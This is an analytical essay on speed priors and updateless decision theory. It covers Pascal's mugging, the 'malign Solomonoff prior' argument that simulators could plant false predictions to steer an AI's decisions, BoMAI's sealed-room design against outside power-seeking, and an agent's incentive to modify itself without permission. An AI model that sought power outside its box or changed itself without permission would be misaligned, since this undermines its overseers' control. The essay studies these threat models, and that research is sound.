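Printing n symbols takes at least n steps, so by the earlier bound on strings that take long to compute, all strings of length n together have weight at most 1/n under S_Kt. After 1,000 symbols, at least 99.9% of the prior weight is missing. If we think of S_Kt as M with a random time limit, the missing weight belongs to worlds that have already ended.

Suppose an agent values a policy at the start by multiplying each reward by the weight of the history that leads to it. A program p that prints one symbol per step has weight 2^(-|p|)/10 at step 10 and 2^(-|p|)/1,000 at step 1,000, so a reward at step 1,000 counts for a hundredth as much as one at step 10. Given a choice between 1 unit at step 10 and 50 units at step 1,000, the agent takes the 1 unit. In a world whose program takes k² steps to print k symbols, a reward at the 1,000th symbol counts for a ten-thousandth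 as much as one at the 10th.

An updating agent has the same preference if it conditions on its history without redistributing the missing weight. At step 10 it gives this world a 1% chance of reaching step 1,000, and at step 500 a 50% chance. But the relative value of two future rewards stays the same as time passes, so the agent has no reason to abandon its plan.

The discount is too shallow to give an endless stream of rewards a finite value. One unit per step adds up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which is about 7.5 after 1,000 steps and 14.4 after a million, and grows without limit. With weights that fall as 1/t², the total would never exceed 1.65. At the usual rate, an agent with no fixed horizon still needs another discount.

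The zero point of the utility scale also matters, because a world that has ended contributes nothing. The agent prefers futures that are quick to compute if rewards are positive, and slow to compute if they are negative. Suppose it expects to lose 100 units at round 1,000. An action that makes the world's program take 100 times as many steps to reach that round makes the loss count only as much as losing 1 unit would have. Adding the same constant to every reward can therefore change which policy is best.

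### Normalisation

Solomonoff normalisation removes this discount by making the weights of the continuations sum to 1 at every step. If only one program is left, its next symbol has probability 1, however long the program has been running. An agent that renormalises this way and has no other discount waits for the 50 units.

Filan and colleagues condition S_Kt without normalising it. Skipping normalisation makes no difference when a predictor only has to guess the next bit, because the missing weight affects both guesses equally, but it matters for an agent that plans several rounds ahead.

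Normalisation also removes part of the time charge between worlds. Suppose worlds A and B have programs of equal length. A takes k steps to print k symbols and B takes k², and their very first symbols differ. These are the shares of the weight that each world has at symbol 1,000:

| Method | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the total weight once, at symbol 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
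| Normalise after every symbol | 50% | 50% |

Both programs need one step to print their first symbol, so normalising at that symbol gives each world half the weight. Each world then has only one continuation, which gets probability 1, so B's growing slowness no longer lowers its weight. If A and B had printed the same first 1,000 symbols and then differed, B would have had about 0.1% of the weight under either method. Stepwise normalisation penalises a world only for the computation it does before the observations distinguish it from its rivals.

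Dividing by the total once keeps the whole charge, but the result depends on the horizon. B's share is about 9% at symbol 10 and 0.1% at symbol 1,000.

A normalised speed prior also lacks one of the two properties that Filan and colleagues use to justify the name, which is that the strings no program can print within t steps have a total weight of at most 1/t. Every string of more than t symbols takes more than t steps to print, and after normalisation these strings have a total weight of 1. The normalised prior still favours the faster of two programs that have printed the same history.

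One can also keep the weights and change the definition of value. Leike compares Hutter's original definition with an alternative. Hutter's adds up the rewards along a whole history and multiplies the sum by the history's weight at the planning horizon, so a reward counts only if the world lasts that long. An agent using this definition may turn down a large reward just before the world ends in favor of tiny rewards that go on forever. The alternative avoids this by counting each reward when it arrives.

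Under S_Kt, Hutter's definition has a further problem. It gives early and late rewards from a program p the same weight, which is 2^(-|p|)/m if the horizon is m and p prints one symbol per step. The total weight at the horizon is at most 1/m, so if the rewards have a finite sum, the value of every policy goes to zero as m grows, and the agent has no basis for choosing among policies.

### Can expected utility diverge?

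In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), Peter de Blanc considers an agent that puts a number into an unknown machine and gets another number out. The agent gives some probability to every computable function that fits the results it has seen so far. De Blanc proves that if the agent's utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of any untried input doesn't converge.

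In the proof, B(j) is the largest output that any of the first j programs in a list of all programs gives for the new input. B is a relative of the busy beaver function and exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. De Blanc adapts the programs behind B to fit the agent's data and produce utilities at least as large as B(j). The theorem assumes that the prior gives each program at least some computable, positive probability, such as 2^(-j) for program j. For infinitely many programs, utility therefore exceeds the reciprocal of probability, so infinitely many terms of the sum have a size of at least 1.

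*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to policies for an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. If utility is unbounded in both directions, no policy has a defined expected utility. This holds after any history, so the agent can't avoid the problem by updating or by committing in advance. De Blanc thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest remedy. He also suggests considering fewer environments, using an uncomputable utility function, or letting utility depend on something other than the agent's perceptions.

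A speed prior violates an assumption of the proof, though it isn't on his list. S_Kt divides a program's weight by its running time, and no computable function of j limits how long program j runs before it prints, so the weights have no computable lower bound. The proof therefore doesn't apply, but expected utility may still diverge. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) proves that for every probability distribution that never increases along a list of outcomes, some utility function that never decreases has a diverging expectation. For example, if each outcome is half as likely as the one before and worth x times as much, the sum diverges when x is at least 2.

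The following results for speed priors are derivations from the definitions. Suppose the utility of a world never exceeds the number of steps its program has run by the horizon. Each program then contributes at most

(2^(-|p|) / t) × t = 2^(-|p|)

and these terms sum to at most 1. Every policy's expected utility is therefore at most 1, whatever the horizon. If weights fall as 1/t^a, the same bound holds for utilities up to t^a. It fails if utility equals any higher power of t, because some short programs run for an incomputably long time before they print.

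The assumption is reasonable if value consists of things that the program has to compute one at a time, such as the lives of simulated people, but it's false if a program can specify a huge value without computing each unit of it. Suppose a 30-bit program prints 100 ones in 100 steps, so the time charge divides its weight of 2^(-30) by 100. If the agent reads the ones as tally marks, the reward is 100 and the program contributes 2^(-30) to expected utility. If the agent reads them as a binary number, the reward is about 10^30 and the contribution is about 10^19. Printing n ones takes about n steps and adds roughly 2 log n bits to the program, while each extra digit doubles the binary number, so the contributions grow without limit.

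De Blanc questions the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions, which he compares to caring about how you perceive your family and not about your family. A speed prior is more helpful to an agent that drops this assumption. If the agent cares only about people whom the program has simulated, an enormous number on a screen is worth nothing by itself. But the agent must also ignore people whom the program will simulate only after the horizon, because S_Kt hasn't yet penalized the time needed to simulate them.

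### Pascal's mugging

In Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced in 2007, a stranger asks you for $5. He says that if you refuse, he will use powers from outside our world to simulate and kill N people. He is almost certainly lying, but a few symbols can name an N so large that, under M, the expected deaths from refusing outweigh the $5.

S_Kt reduces this chance as N grows, because simulating N people takes at least N steps. Suppose the ordinary world, where the stranger is lying, takes 2^400 steps, the earlier estimate for our universe. The world where he is honest needs b extra bits of program and N extra steps. Measured in lives in the ordinary world, paying is then worth

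N × 2^(-b) × 2^400 / (2^400 + N)

With b = 100, this gives:

| People threatened | Value of paying under M | Value of paying under S_Kt |
|---|---|---|
| 2^200 | 2^100 lives | 2^100 lives |
| 2^400 | 2^300 lives | 2^299 lives |
| 2^1,000 | 2^900 lives | about 2^300 lives |
| 2^1,000,000 | 2^999,900 lives | about 2^300 lives |

The speed prior limits what the stranger can gain by naming a larger number, but the limit is about 10^90 lives, so the agent still hands over the $5. It refuses an arbitrarily large threat only if b is more than about 400, or about 320 if simulating each person took 2^80 steps.

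This doesn't contradict the bound of 1 on expected utility, which applies to the prior as a whole. One life in the ordinary world contributes less than 2^(-400) to that expected utility. An updating agent gets the same figures, because the stranger says exactly the same thing in both worlds.

### Are vast populations neglected?

Suppose two worlds have equally long programs and use the same number of steps per person, but one has 10^10 people and the other has 10^40. If computing people takes up most of the running time, the larger world gets 10^(-30) times as much weight under S_Kt. A benefit to one person in the larger world then counts 10^(-30) times as much as the same benefit to one person in the smaller world, so benefiting everyone in either world counts the same in total.

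One might object that this neglects people just because there are many of them. If the weights are beliefs, the agent can reply that the larger world is less likely to exist, though the agent would still need a reason to think it exactly that much less likely. If the weights express concern, as Dai proposed, the objection is harder to answer, because each of the 10^40 people has as much to lose as anyone in the smaller world.

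The time charge also lowers the weight of future generations within a single world. Suppose the number of people who have ever lived grows in proportion to the steps computed so far, and the future will take about a trillion (2^40) times as many steps as the past. Without a discount, the future counts a trillion times as much as the past. With weights that fall as 1/t, each doubling of the computation adds the same amount of value, and the whole future counts about 28 times as much as the past would if everyone in it were given today's weight. With 1/t², even an endless future counts no more than the past does on that same basis.

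### How could simulated agents influence the Solomonoff prior?

Very large worlds cause another problem if agents inside them know about the prior. Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the Solomonoff prior may be "malign", as *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

M ignores running time, so a short program can get a lot of weight even if it computes a whole universe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. He guesses that the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and an instruction for reading one cell at intervals might together take about 16 bytes. He puts the plausible range at 10 to 1,000 bytes.

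Over a very long run, intelligent agents in this universe may gain control of most of it. They could work out that their physics is simple, and that someone in another universe might be using M to make an important decision. They would then simulate the other universe and find the places in their own from which a short program would most likely read its output. If they wrote accurate predictions of the other universe's data there, M could keep giving that program significant weight. When the important decision came, they could write a false prediction that served their own goals.

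The ordinary hypothesis is a program that computes our universe and picks out the camera or keyboard whose data we want to predict. Pointing to one camera takes many bits. The simulators' program also has to point to a place, but the simulators can choose one that is easy to describe. They can also concentrate on the cases they care about. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of M that favours the simulators, and that about one in 1,000 decisions matters to them. If they ignored everything else, they would multiply their influence by 10^9 to 10^12, equivalent to 30 to 40 bits.

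One objection is that the simulators can't see the machine's output tape. Nothing in their universe shows which cells the program reads, or whether it prints a cell as 0 or 1. Defenders of the argument reply that the simulators can write to many likely places at once. Most of these attempts will fail, but most ways of reading data out of our universe don't pick out our camera either. We can only guess how the fraction of attempts that succeed compares with the fraction of ways that pick out our camera.

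Simulators with opposite goals might also cancel each other out. Xu replies that the simplest of these universes may have most of the influence, and that if 100 universes were equally influential, each could act with 1% probability and leave the others alone.

### Does a time charge remove the threat?

Xu notes that a speed prior might reduce the weight of such programs, since agents have to evolve, learn their physics and simulate other universes before they can predict anything. But computing our own universe also takes a long time, so the effect depends on how much longer the simulators' program takes. Under S_Kt, that program loses a length advantage of 30 to 40 bits if it takes 2^30 to 2^40 times as many steps. Under S_Fast, each bit of program length counts twice, so the same advantage disappears only at 2^60 to 2^80 times as many steps. A simulation that took 2^50 times as many steps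 as our universe's own program would lose its advantage under S_Kt but keep it under S_Fast.

These figures are for simulators that recompute our whole history, but simulators may find a quicker approximation. Suppose some set of shortcuts cuts the running time by a factor of 2^100 but takes 10,000 bits to write down. An ordinary program would have to contain those bits, and the added length would outweigh the time saved. The program for a universe whose scientists discover the shortcuts doesn't have to contain them, so the time charge favours the simulators if the discovery takes few steps compared with computing our history.

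Xu also reports Evan Hubinger's argument that a program can be fast overall while running slower programs inside it. For example, a fast way to classify images might be to search for a neural network that can do it and then run that network. Requiring the network to be as fast as possible could lengthen the search and make the whole program slower. The faster program may therefore use a slower network, which has spare computation that could serve some other goal.

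*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* doubts that the speed prior would help, because a hypothesis needn't simulate anyone. The post imagines aliens who build "zoos", real planets that resemble Earth, so that they can control what happens on them at the decisive moment. A short program could reason abstractly about how likely Earth is to be such a zoo, which takes much less time than computing the aliens' universe. A commenter objects that this program would still have to simulate the aliens to know what they would write. The objection is strong if the aliens' message is long and specific. If they only had to change a yes to a no, a rough idea of their goals might be enough to predict it.

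*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* discusses a general condition for any attack of this kind: understanding the prior well enough to control it must take less computing power than using it. A commenter on the post thinks this condition is easy to meet because algorithms for the same problem almost always differ widely in efficiency. An attacker may also need to understand only the one prediction they want to influence. This matters for S_Kt, which can take doubly exponential time to compute.

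The threat may not depend much on the choice of prior. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that it depends little on Solomonoff induction. A reviewer in the comments on Xu's post agrees, and says that the attack can also apply to speed priors and neural networks. According to the reviewer, the attack requires only a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what other civilisations would want. An agent with these features might conclude that it is in a simulation because that best explains its observations. Changing the rate of the time charge would change how much evidence the agent needs for that conclusion, but wouldn't rule it out.

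### Charging for memory instead

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses a prior that penalises memory instead of time. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI, works in a sealed room with a human operator who gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent cares only about reward in the current episode. If it understands this, it has nothing to gain from power outside the room.

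The agent may learn a wrong model of where its reward comes from. In one possible model, reward comes from what the operator enters during the episode. In another, it comes from a number in the computer's memory, which someone outside could still change after the door opens. If nobody tampers with the memory, the two models make the same predictions, so ordinary experience can't distinguish them. An agent that believed the second model would have a reason to seek power outside.

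Cohen and colleagues address this with a Space Requirements Assumption, which is roughly that an accurate model in which reward depends on the outside world needs more memory than one that covers only the room. A strong enough penalty on memory then makes the agent settle on the room-only model, which is harmless. Under this and their other assumptions, they prove that BoMAI eventually becomes unambitious with a probability as close to 1 as desired, while reaching at least human-level intelligence.

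A penalty on memory suits this purpose because a program that models the outside world has to store that world's state, no matter how quickly it can update it. The form of the penalty also matters. Suppose modelling the outside world takes a million extra memory cells and doubles the running time. S_Kt penalizes the extra time by one bit, while a prior that halved a model's weight for each extra cell would penalize the extra memory by a million bits. The memory penalty would also apply to simulators who have to store both their own universe and our room, unless an abstract argument could replace the simulation.

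But a charge this heavy also penalizes accurate models. If the room itself takes a million cells to model well, the agent needs about a million bits of evidence before it prefers that model to random guessing, which takes almost no memory. The assumption may also be false. The operator remembers the outside world and has plans for it, so a model that predicts the operator accurately may already contain much of what the harmful model needs.

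The theorem covers only the agent's behaviour in the limit. Cohen and colleagues make only informal claims about its earlier behaviour, and *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the paper, has the same limitation. The 2021 version suggests that an agent certain to become unambitious is probably unambitious throughout, and that an agent expecting no reward after the door opens has no use for plans about the outside world. Both versions say that BoMAI is not practical.

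### Simulators and a policy chosen once

BoMAI learns from experience, so it can correct its model if it runs long enough. An agent that fixes its policy at the start has to weigh the simulators' worlds against the real one before it has any evidence, and its choice depends on what it values. Suppose the simulated versions of a decision have 1,000 times the weight of the real one, but the real decision affects ten billion people and the simulated ones affect only what the agent sees next. An agent that cares about people multiplies weight by stakes and acts for the real world. If the agent cares only about its observations, the stakes are the same in both cases, so the simulators' worlds dominate its choice.

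A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign* makes a similar point about copies of a person who may or may not be on the real Earth. But the commenter adds that the agent needs the correct utility function, and that simulators could corrupt what it learns if it learns its values by observing a human. The post itself warns that if the rule about which places matter wrongly counts a region of space as important, aliens could exploit the mistake by giving their fake Earths control over that region.

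Simulators can also raise the real stakes by promising to help or harm people in their own universe depending on the agent's policy. This combines a trade between worlds with Pascal's mugging. If they have to compute every person they threaten, S_Kt limits the value of giving in, but by the figures above that limit may still be about 2^300 lives.

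## Is limiting an agent's own reasoning the same as charging the world for its computation?

A speed prior gives less weight to worlds whose programs take more steps. The agent also has to work out what would happen in each world, and at some point it must stop and commit to a policy. The prior's weighting and the limit on the agent's reasoning are easy to confuse because both reduce the influence of long computations.

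### Two budgets

Suppose a world's program multiplies two secret primes, shows the agent the 2,048-bit product, and rewards it for naming one of the factors. The multiplication takes perhaps a million steps, so the time charge under S_Kt is only about 20 bits. But the agent needs about 2^112 steps to factor the product, by the estimate used earlier.

Suppose a world's program simulates weather for 2^100 steps and then gives a reward if the agent pressed the left button at the start. An agent that can read the program sees that the weather makes no difference and presses left after a few thousand steps of thought, but S_Kt still divides the world's weight by 2^100.

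When the world program has to run the agent, as in Dai's model, the agent's reasoning counts toward the world's computation. If the rest of the world takes 2^40 steps, an agent that thinks for 2^30 steps lowers its world's weight under S_Kt by only 0.1%. Thinking for 2^50 steps divides the weight by about 1,000. If utilities are positive, the extra thought is worthwhile only if it makes the outcome about 1,000 times as good.

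Limiting an agent's reasoning makes it uncertain about a world that takes a long time to compute, whereas a time penalty makes that world matter less to the agent. Suppose that pressing a button in such a world gains 1,000 units if a calculation of 2^100 steps ends in 1, and loses 1,000 if it ends in 0. An agent with little time to think and no time penalty treats the final bit like a coin toss. If someone showed it a short proof that the bit was 1, it would press the button even if doing so lost 900 units in a world that is quick to compute and has an equally long program. An agent with S_Kt might know that the bit was 1 and still divide the 1,000 units by 2^100.

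### A mugging on a digit of pi

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov's sequel to his original post, replaces Omega's coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. An even digit counts as tails and an odd one as heads. Omega tells you the digit is 8 and asks for the $100. *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this kind of game a counterlogical mugging.

Before anyone calculates the digit, it is reasonable to treat odd and even as equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950, as with the coin. Suppose the calculation takes 2^30 steps. An agent that commits after 2^20 steps will choose to pay. One that commits after 2^40 steps will have calculated that the digit is even, so it will refuse unless it puts the chance of a mistake above 1 in 101.

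A speed prior can't supply the even odds. Every program that calculates the digit correctly gets 8, so neither M nor S_Kt gives any weight to a world where Omega correctly finds an odd digit. An agent that could calculate expected utilities exactly under either prior would refuse. Stopping every world program after T steps doesn't produce even odds either. If Omega needs more than T steps to find the digit, its world is left out of the total and the agent has no reason to pay or to refuse. In Dai's scheme, the odds have to come from the "mathematical intuition subroutine", which estimates what the world programs do.

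One could apply a speed prior to mathematics by treating the digits of pi as the string to predict. Suppose a 1,000-bit program prints n digits in about n² steps. Its Kt value for 10,000 digits is about 1,027 bits, including a time penalty of 27 bits, whereas copying out just the first 1,000 digits takes about 3,300 bits. The time penalty is therefore too small to cast doubt on the program's output, and someone who has seen those 1,000 digits and can calculate S_Kt is almost certain of the 10,000th. The digit stays uncertain only for an agent that hasn't yet run the short program for about 2^27 steps.

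It is also unclear what Omega has to work out. To predict what you would do if an odd digit were even, Nesov's Omega finds the part of your program that determines the digit's parity, replaces its result with "even", and runs the rest. One commenter asked what would happen if the game used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi, since nobody knows how a person would act if 0 were odd. The commenter argued that the answer depends on how Omega is programmed, so no decision procedure can be right for every Omega. The difficulty disappears if Omega only predicts what you would do when *told* that the digit was even, because it can run your program with that input.

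*Doubts about Updatelessness* adds that an agent may calculate pi in many ways, some too well disguised for Omega to find. Two agents that would act identically could then get different prizes because Omega managed to alter the calculation in only one of them. The post concludes that such a game is unfair, since it rewards how an agent thinks instead of what it does.

### Should a calculation count as an observation?

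*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes a weak agent that has to write a program for a stronger successor, which will play the game on a digit of pi and will be able to calculate the digit. The weak agent only has to decide whether the successor should pay, which amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The weak agent considers odd and even equally likely, so it takes the bet and wants a successor that pays even when the digit's parity is as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2 = 4. If agents should always do what they would have committed to, they seem to need fixed probabilities for mathematical statements, and to keep using those probabilities even after calculating the answers.

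One commenter disputes this conclusion by distinguishing observations from calculations. An agent learns from an observation which of its possible worlds it is in, but from a calculation it learns what those worlds contain, so it may find that it was wrong about the value of its policy from the start. On this view, the agent should refuse once it has calculated the digit. An agent that discovers that its world takes a lot of computation does not have this reason to refuse, because the speed prior included that world from the beginning, with its intended weight.

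*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a method developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013 for constructing fixed odds. It starts with two theories, one that adds to ordinary arithmetic the claim that the digit is even, and one that adds the claim that it is odd. One of them must be inconsistent, but someone who hasn't calculated the digit can't tell which. The agent samples random proofs from both, with long proofs less likely, and discards the invalid ones. The probability of each utility u is then its share of the remaining proofs of the form "if I run program B, my utility is u".

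Weighting proofs by length deals with the problem that the inconsistent theory can prove anything from its contradiction. Suppose the only proofs about a program are a 100-bit one that follows its consequences to a utility of 5, and a 110-bit one that uses the contradiction to derive a utility of 0. If each extra bit halves a proof's chance, the utility of 5 gets a probability of 1,024/1,025. This resembles a penalty on running time, but it applies to the agent's reasoning. A short proof can be about a world that runs for an enormous number of steps, and the weighting does not penalize that world for its running time.

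The agent chooses which program to run next rather than which action to take. If it chose actions directly, it might accept an even bet on a digit that it could easily have calculated. By choosing a program, it can calculate the digit when someone offers a simple bet, and pay regardless of the digit when Omega asks.

### When the predictor is weaker than the agent

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to take both. In a version called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor.

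Suppose the predictor takes 2^20 steps and the agent can take 2^40. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether the closed box is full. Either way, taking both boxes gets it $1,000 more than taking only the closed box. The predictor can't repeat all of the agent's reasoning, but it can prove that an agent that learns the prediction and treats it as settled will take both boxes. The predictor therefore leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

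An agent that commits to taking one box after 2^15 steps gets $1,000,000, because the predictor has time to repeat those steps and verify the commitment. The agent does better by committing before it can know the prediction.

Penalizing the world for its computation time doesn't keep the agent ignorant in this way. The predictor is quick, so its world gets a relatively small penalty, and an agent that runs programs in order of Kt-cost may simulate the prediction early. If the world program has to run the agent, the agent loses up to 20 bits of weight by thinking for 2^40 steps. That gives it a reason to think less, whether or not there is a predictor.

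### Committing from an early state of a logical inductor

A logical inductor, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which programs trade bets on statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. Demski and colleagues explain that the goal is beliefs that are hard to exploit with a set of bets that guarantees a profit. The difficulty depends on the length and running time of the program needed to exploit them. Levin complexity combines the same two quantities, but here they measure how hard it is to find a mistake in the agent's beliefs.

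Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) has the agent choose a policy from an early state of the market. The policy is itself a program, which reads the prices in a later state and returns an action. The agent can therefore use later calculations, but only in the way that its early beliefs recommended. Suppose again that the digit of pi takes 2^30 steps to calculate and the predictor takes 2^20:

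| Steps before committing | Mugging on pi | Weaker predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 2^15 | pays | takes one box |
| 2^25 | pays | takes both boxes |
| 2^35 | refuses | takes both boxes |

An agent that commits early can also exploit a careless predictor. If the predictor fills the box whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to take only that box, the agent can commit to taking both boxes almost 5% of the time, which adds nearly $50 on average. If the predictor instead fills the box in proportion to its confidence, the agent does best by always taking only that box.

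In another of Demski's cases, a creator runs an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Once it knows that it exists, planting them only makes it worse off. If it chooses its policy before working out whether it exists, it plants them. It can't choose this way if its early beliefs already include sense data or facts about itself that reveal its existence.

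The first prices in the market can be almost anything, so an agent that commits early may choose its whole policy using beliefs that give substantial probability to absurd claims. Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick" because it works only if the agent commits after its beliefs become sensible but before it learns a fact it would do better not to know. The post gives no general rule for finding that moment, and there may be no moment that suits every problem.

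Some problems also defeat the method no matter when the agent commits. In one called Troll Bridge, a troll blows up a bridge if the agent crosses it as a random experiment, but not if the agent crosses deliberately. Demski argues that the agent will still find a proof, based on Löb's theorem, that it shouldn't cross deliberately. If the agent gets more time to think in each successive round, committing earlier only delays the proof. Demski had not checked the proof sketch in detail.

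### Which facts should the agent learn first?

*Doubts about Updatelessness* offers a partial answer with two random bits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second matches it 75% of the time. Omega gives the agent $2 when the second bit is 1, but only if the agent would pay $1 when it is 0. A policy of always paying is worth $0.50. If the agent may look at the first bit before choosing its policy, it can refuse when that bit is 0 and pay when it is 1, which is worth

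0.5 × (0.75 × $2 - 0.25 × $1) = $0.625

Looking helps because Omega changes only the second bit when it imagines what the agent would have done. If Omega might also change the first bit, the agent may do better by choosing its policy before it looks. The post concludes that an agent should learn everything that stays the same in the predictor's imagined case before it commits.

Demski and colleagues make a similar point with a coin of unknown bias. Omega shows the agent some practice tosses, then tosses the coin a final time. On heads, Omega asks for $10, and on tails it gives the agent $100 if the agent would have paid on heads. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing the same practice tosses, the agent should pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. If every possible bias was equally likely at first, ten heads in a row raise this probability to 11/12, so the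 agent refuses. But if Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of which ones it saw.

In the trade between a world that takes little computation to run and one that takes a lot, the predictor in the first world predicts what the agent would do in the second. Evidence that the world takes a lot of computation is exactly what differs between the two, so the rule from *Doubts about Updatelessness* does not permit an agent with a speed prior to learn it before committing.

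### Kosoy's metric

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected utility across environments drawn from a Solomonoff distribution. In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, Kosoy objects that nobody could verify such a score. Kosoy argues that natural selection produced intelligence with limited computing resources, so it must be possible to measure intelligence with limited resources too. But a random program in the Solomonoff distribution may run for any length of time, and simulating one takes, on average, more computation than any computer could finish.

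This is an argument in favor of penalizing worlds for their computation. Under S_Kt, the earlier method of stopping every world after 100 steps would measure a score to within 0.01, but that score would come almost entirely from worlds too short for intelligence to matter. The argument from evolution is also weaker than it looks, because natural selection tested animals in the environment they lived in, which didn't require averaging their success over all possible programs.

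Kosoy considers replacing the Solomonoff distribution with the closest one that allows efficient induction, but isn't convinced this would be conceptually right. Her own proposal instead limits the computation used to predict the agent's utility. It compares two programs that each have T steps to make this prediction. Both receive the laws of the world and the random numbers that determine chance events, but only one is told which program the agent runs. The difference in their accuracy measures how much that information improves the prediction.

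With a very small T, neither predictor has time to use the information. With a very large T, the uninformed predictor can work out the agent's program from the laws of the world, so supplying the program adds nothing. The information is most useful at some T in between, where the consequences of a choice are predictable but the choice isn't. Kosoy evaluates the agent at that point. This settles how long to think before committing, which Demski's method leaves open, although Kosoy hadn't proved that any agent is best by this standard.

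Her later, fully updateless metric scores programs for a particular machine, so the agent has only that machine's resources. The metric weights physical worlds by the raw Solomonoff prior, without updating on anything, and handles uncertainty about mathematics by sampling proofs. A world that takes a lot of computation therefore keeps all its weight. In the earlier trade between two worlds with 30-bit programs, this agent would give up at most one unit in one world to gain one in the other, like an updateless agent that uses M. The agent may misjudge what happens in a world that takes a lot of computation, but better reasoning can correct that mistake.

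### Open-minded updatelessness

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider agents that commit before they have thought of every relevant possibility. They worry that early AI systems might rush into commitments to get ahead of one another. Under their proposal, an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility forms a new prior that includes it, then works out which policy it would have chosen from that prior. It doesn't condition the new prior on what it has observed, so it can still pay Omega after the coin lands tails.

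An exact speed prior already covers every program on its reference machine, so an agent that could use one would never become aware of a new computable world. An agent with limited time will have considered only some of these worlds. Macé and colleagues would let it add a world it had overlooked, with the weight that S_Kt gives that world. It could also add a speed prior defined on a quantum machine if it hadn't thought of one before. But it would change nothing on discovering that it lives in a world that takes a lot of computation, if it had already considered that world.

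Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) describes a game in which Omega returns every week to ask for $100 on the basis of the same coin toss, and would have brought $10,000 every week if the toss had gone the other way. An agent that follows standard updateless choice pays forever. Demski expects many readers to start doubting this policy after a hundred weeks, especially if the game uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

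In a second example, an agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards richly reward agents that follow an updating agent's policy, so an updateless agent will refuse Omega on Earth, however clear it becomes that it isn't in Lizard World. A broad prior contains many worlds like this, and penalizing computation time changes which of them have influence. If Lizard World takes a billionth as many steps as Earth and has an equally long program, S_Kt gives its rewards a billion times as much weight as Earth's.

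Demski considers Eventual Learning, under which the agent acts on an old version of its updated beliefs, and every observation eventually enters that version. For example, in week t it might use its beliefs from week t/2. If it got conclusive evidence in week 10 that its world required a lot of computation, it would keep trading at a billion to one until week 20 and then stop. Demski doesn't endorse this as a requirement of rationality. As with updating in general, the earlier agent would want to prevent it.

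The post's main proposal is to learn which prior one endorses. Suppose an AI system has to use its designers' prior, but they can't say which of two candidates it is. Averaging the two and keeping the average forever would be a mistake if the system could later find out which was right. Demski thinks people are in a similar position with their own priors.

Someone undecided between M and S_Kt, who averages them with equal credence in each, gives the two 30-bit worlds almost equal weight. They would therefore give up at most about one unit in the world that takes more computation to gain one in the other. If they came to endorse S_Kt on reflection, they would give up as many as 2^30 units. Demski's proposal allows such changes.

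It is hard to say what should count as learning about the prior. If someone sees a large quantum computer work and decides that their prior penalized computation time too heavily, they are revising the prior because of an observation, which updateless choice forbids. A predictor could also reward agents that never make such revisions. Revising the prior is therefore most clearly permitted when the reason is an argument about priors that would have been just as good before the agent observed anything.

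### Would the agent want to change itself?

An agent might change its prior without permission if it expected to gain by doing so. Demski and colleagues give conditions under which an updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though they describe these tiling results as mathematical sketches.

The simplest theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. The theorem's main assumption is fairness, meaning that utility depends only on the agent's behaviour, not on how the agent arrives at it. For every policy that involves self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. By fairness, the two policies have the same utility, so self-modification never increases utility. The theorem applies to any prior, but Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a later decision that it can't predict.

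A more realistic agent chooses one response at a time, as in Dai's first algorithm, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or green button twice, with its memory erased in between, and knows which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is more than 2/3 likely to be red, it presses red. The theorem for this kind of agent has to assume that such failures don't occur. It also assumes that each self-modification changes only one response.

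A further assumption is that the agent can estimate how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to replace this assumption with an error that averages out to zero as the agent learns.

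A speed prior can violate fairness when the world program runs the agent, because faster thinking then raises the world's weight. Suppose the agent takes 2^60 steps to decide and everything else takes 2^40. By rewriting itself to make the same choices in 2^40 steps, it would multiply its world's weight under S_Kt by about 2^19. If utilities are positive, it strictly prefers to do so, even though its behaviour stays the same. (This is a derivation from the definitions, and not a result in the paper.)

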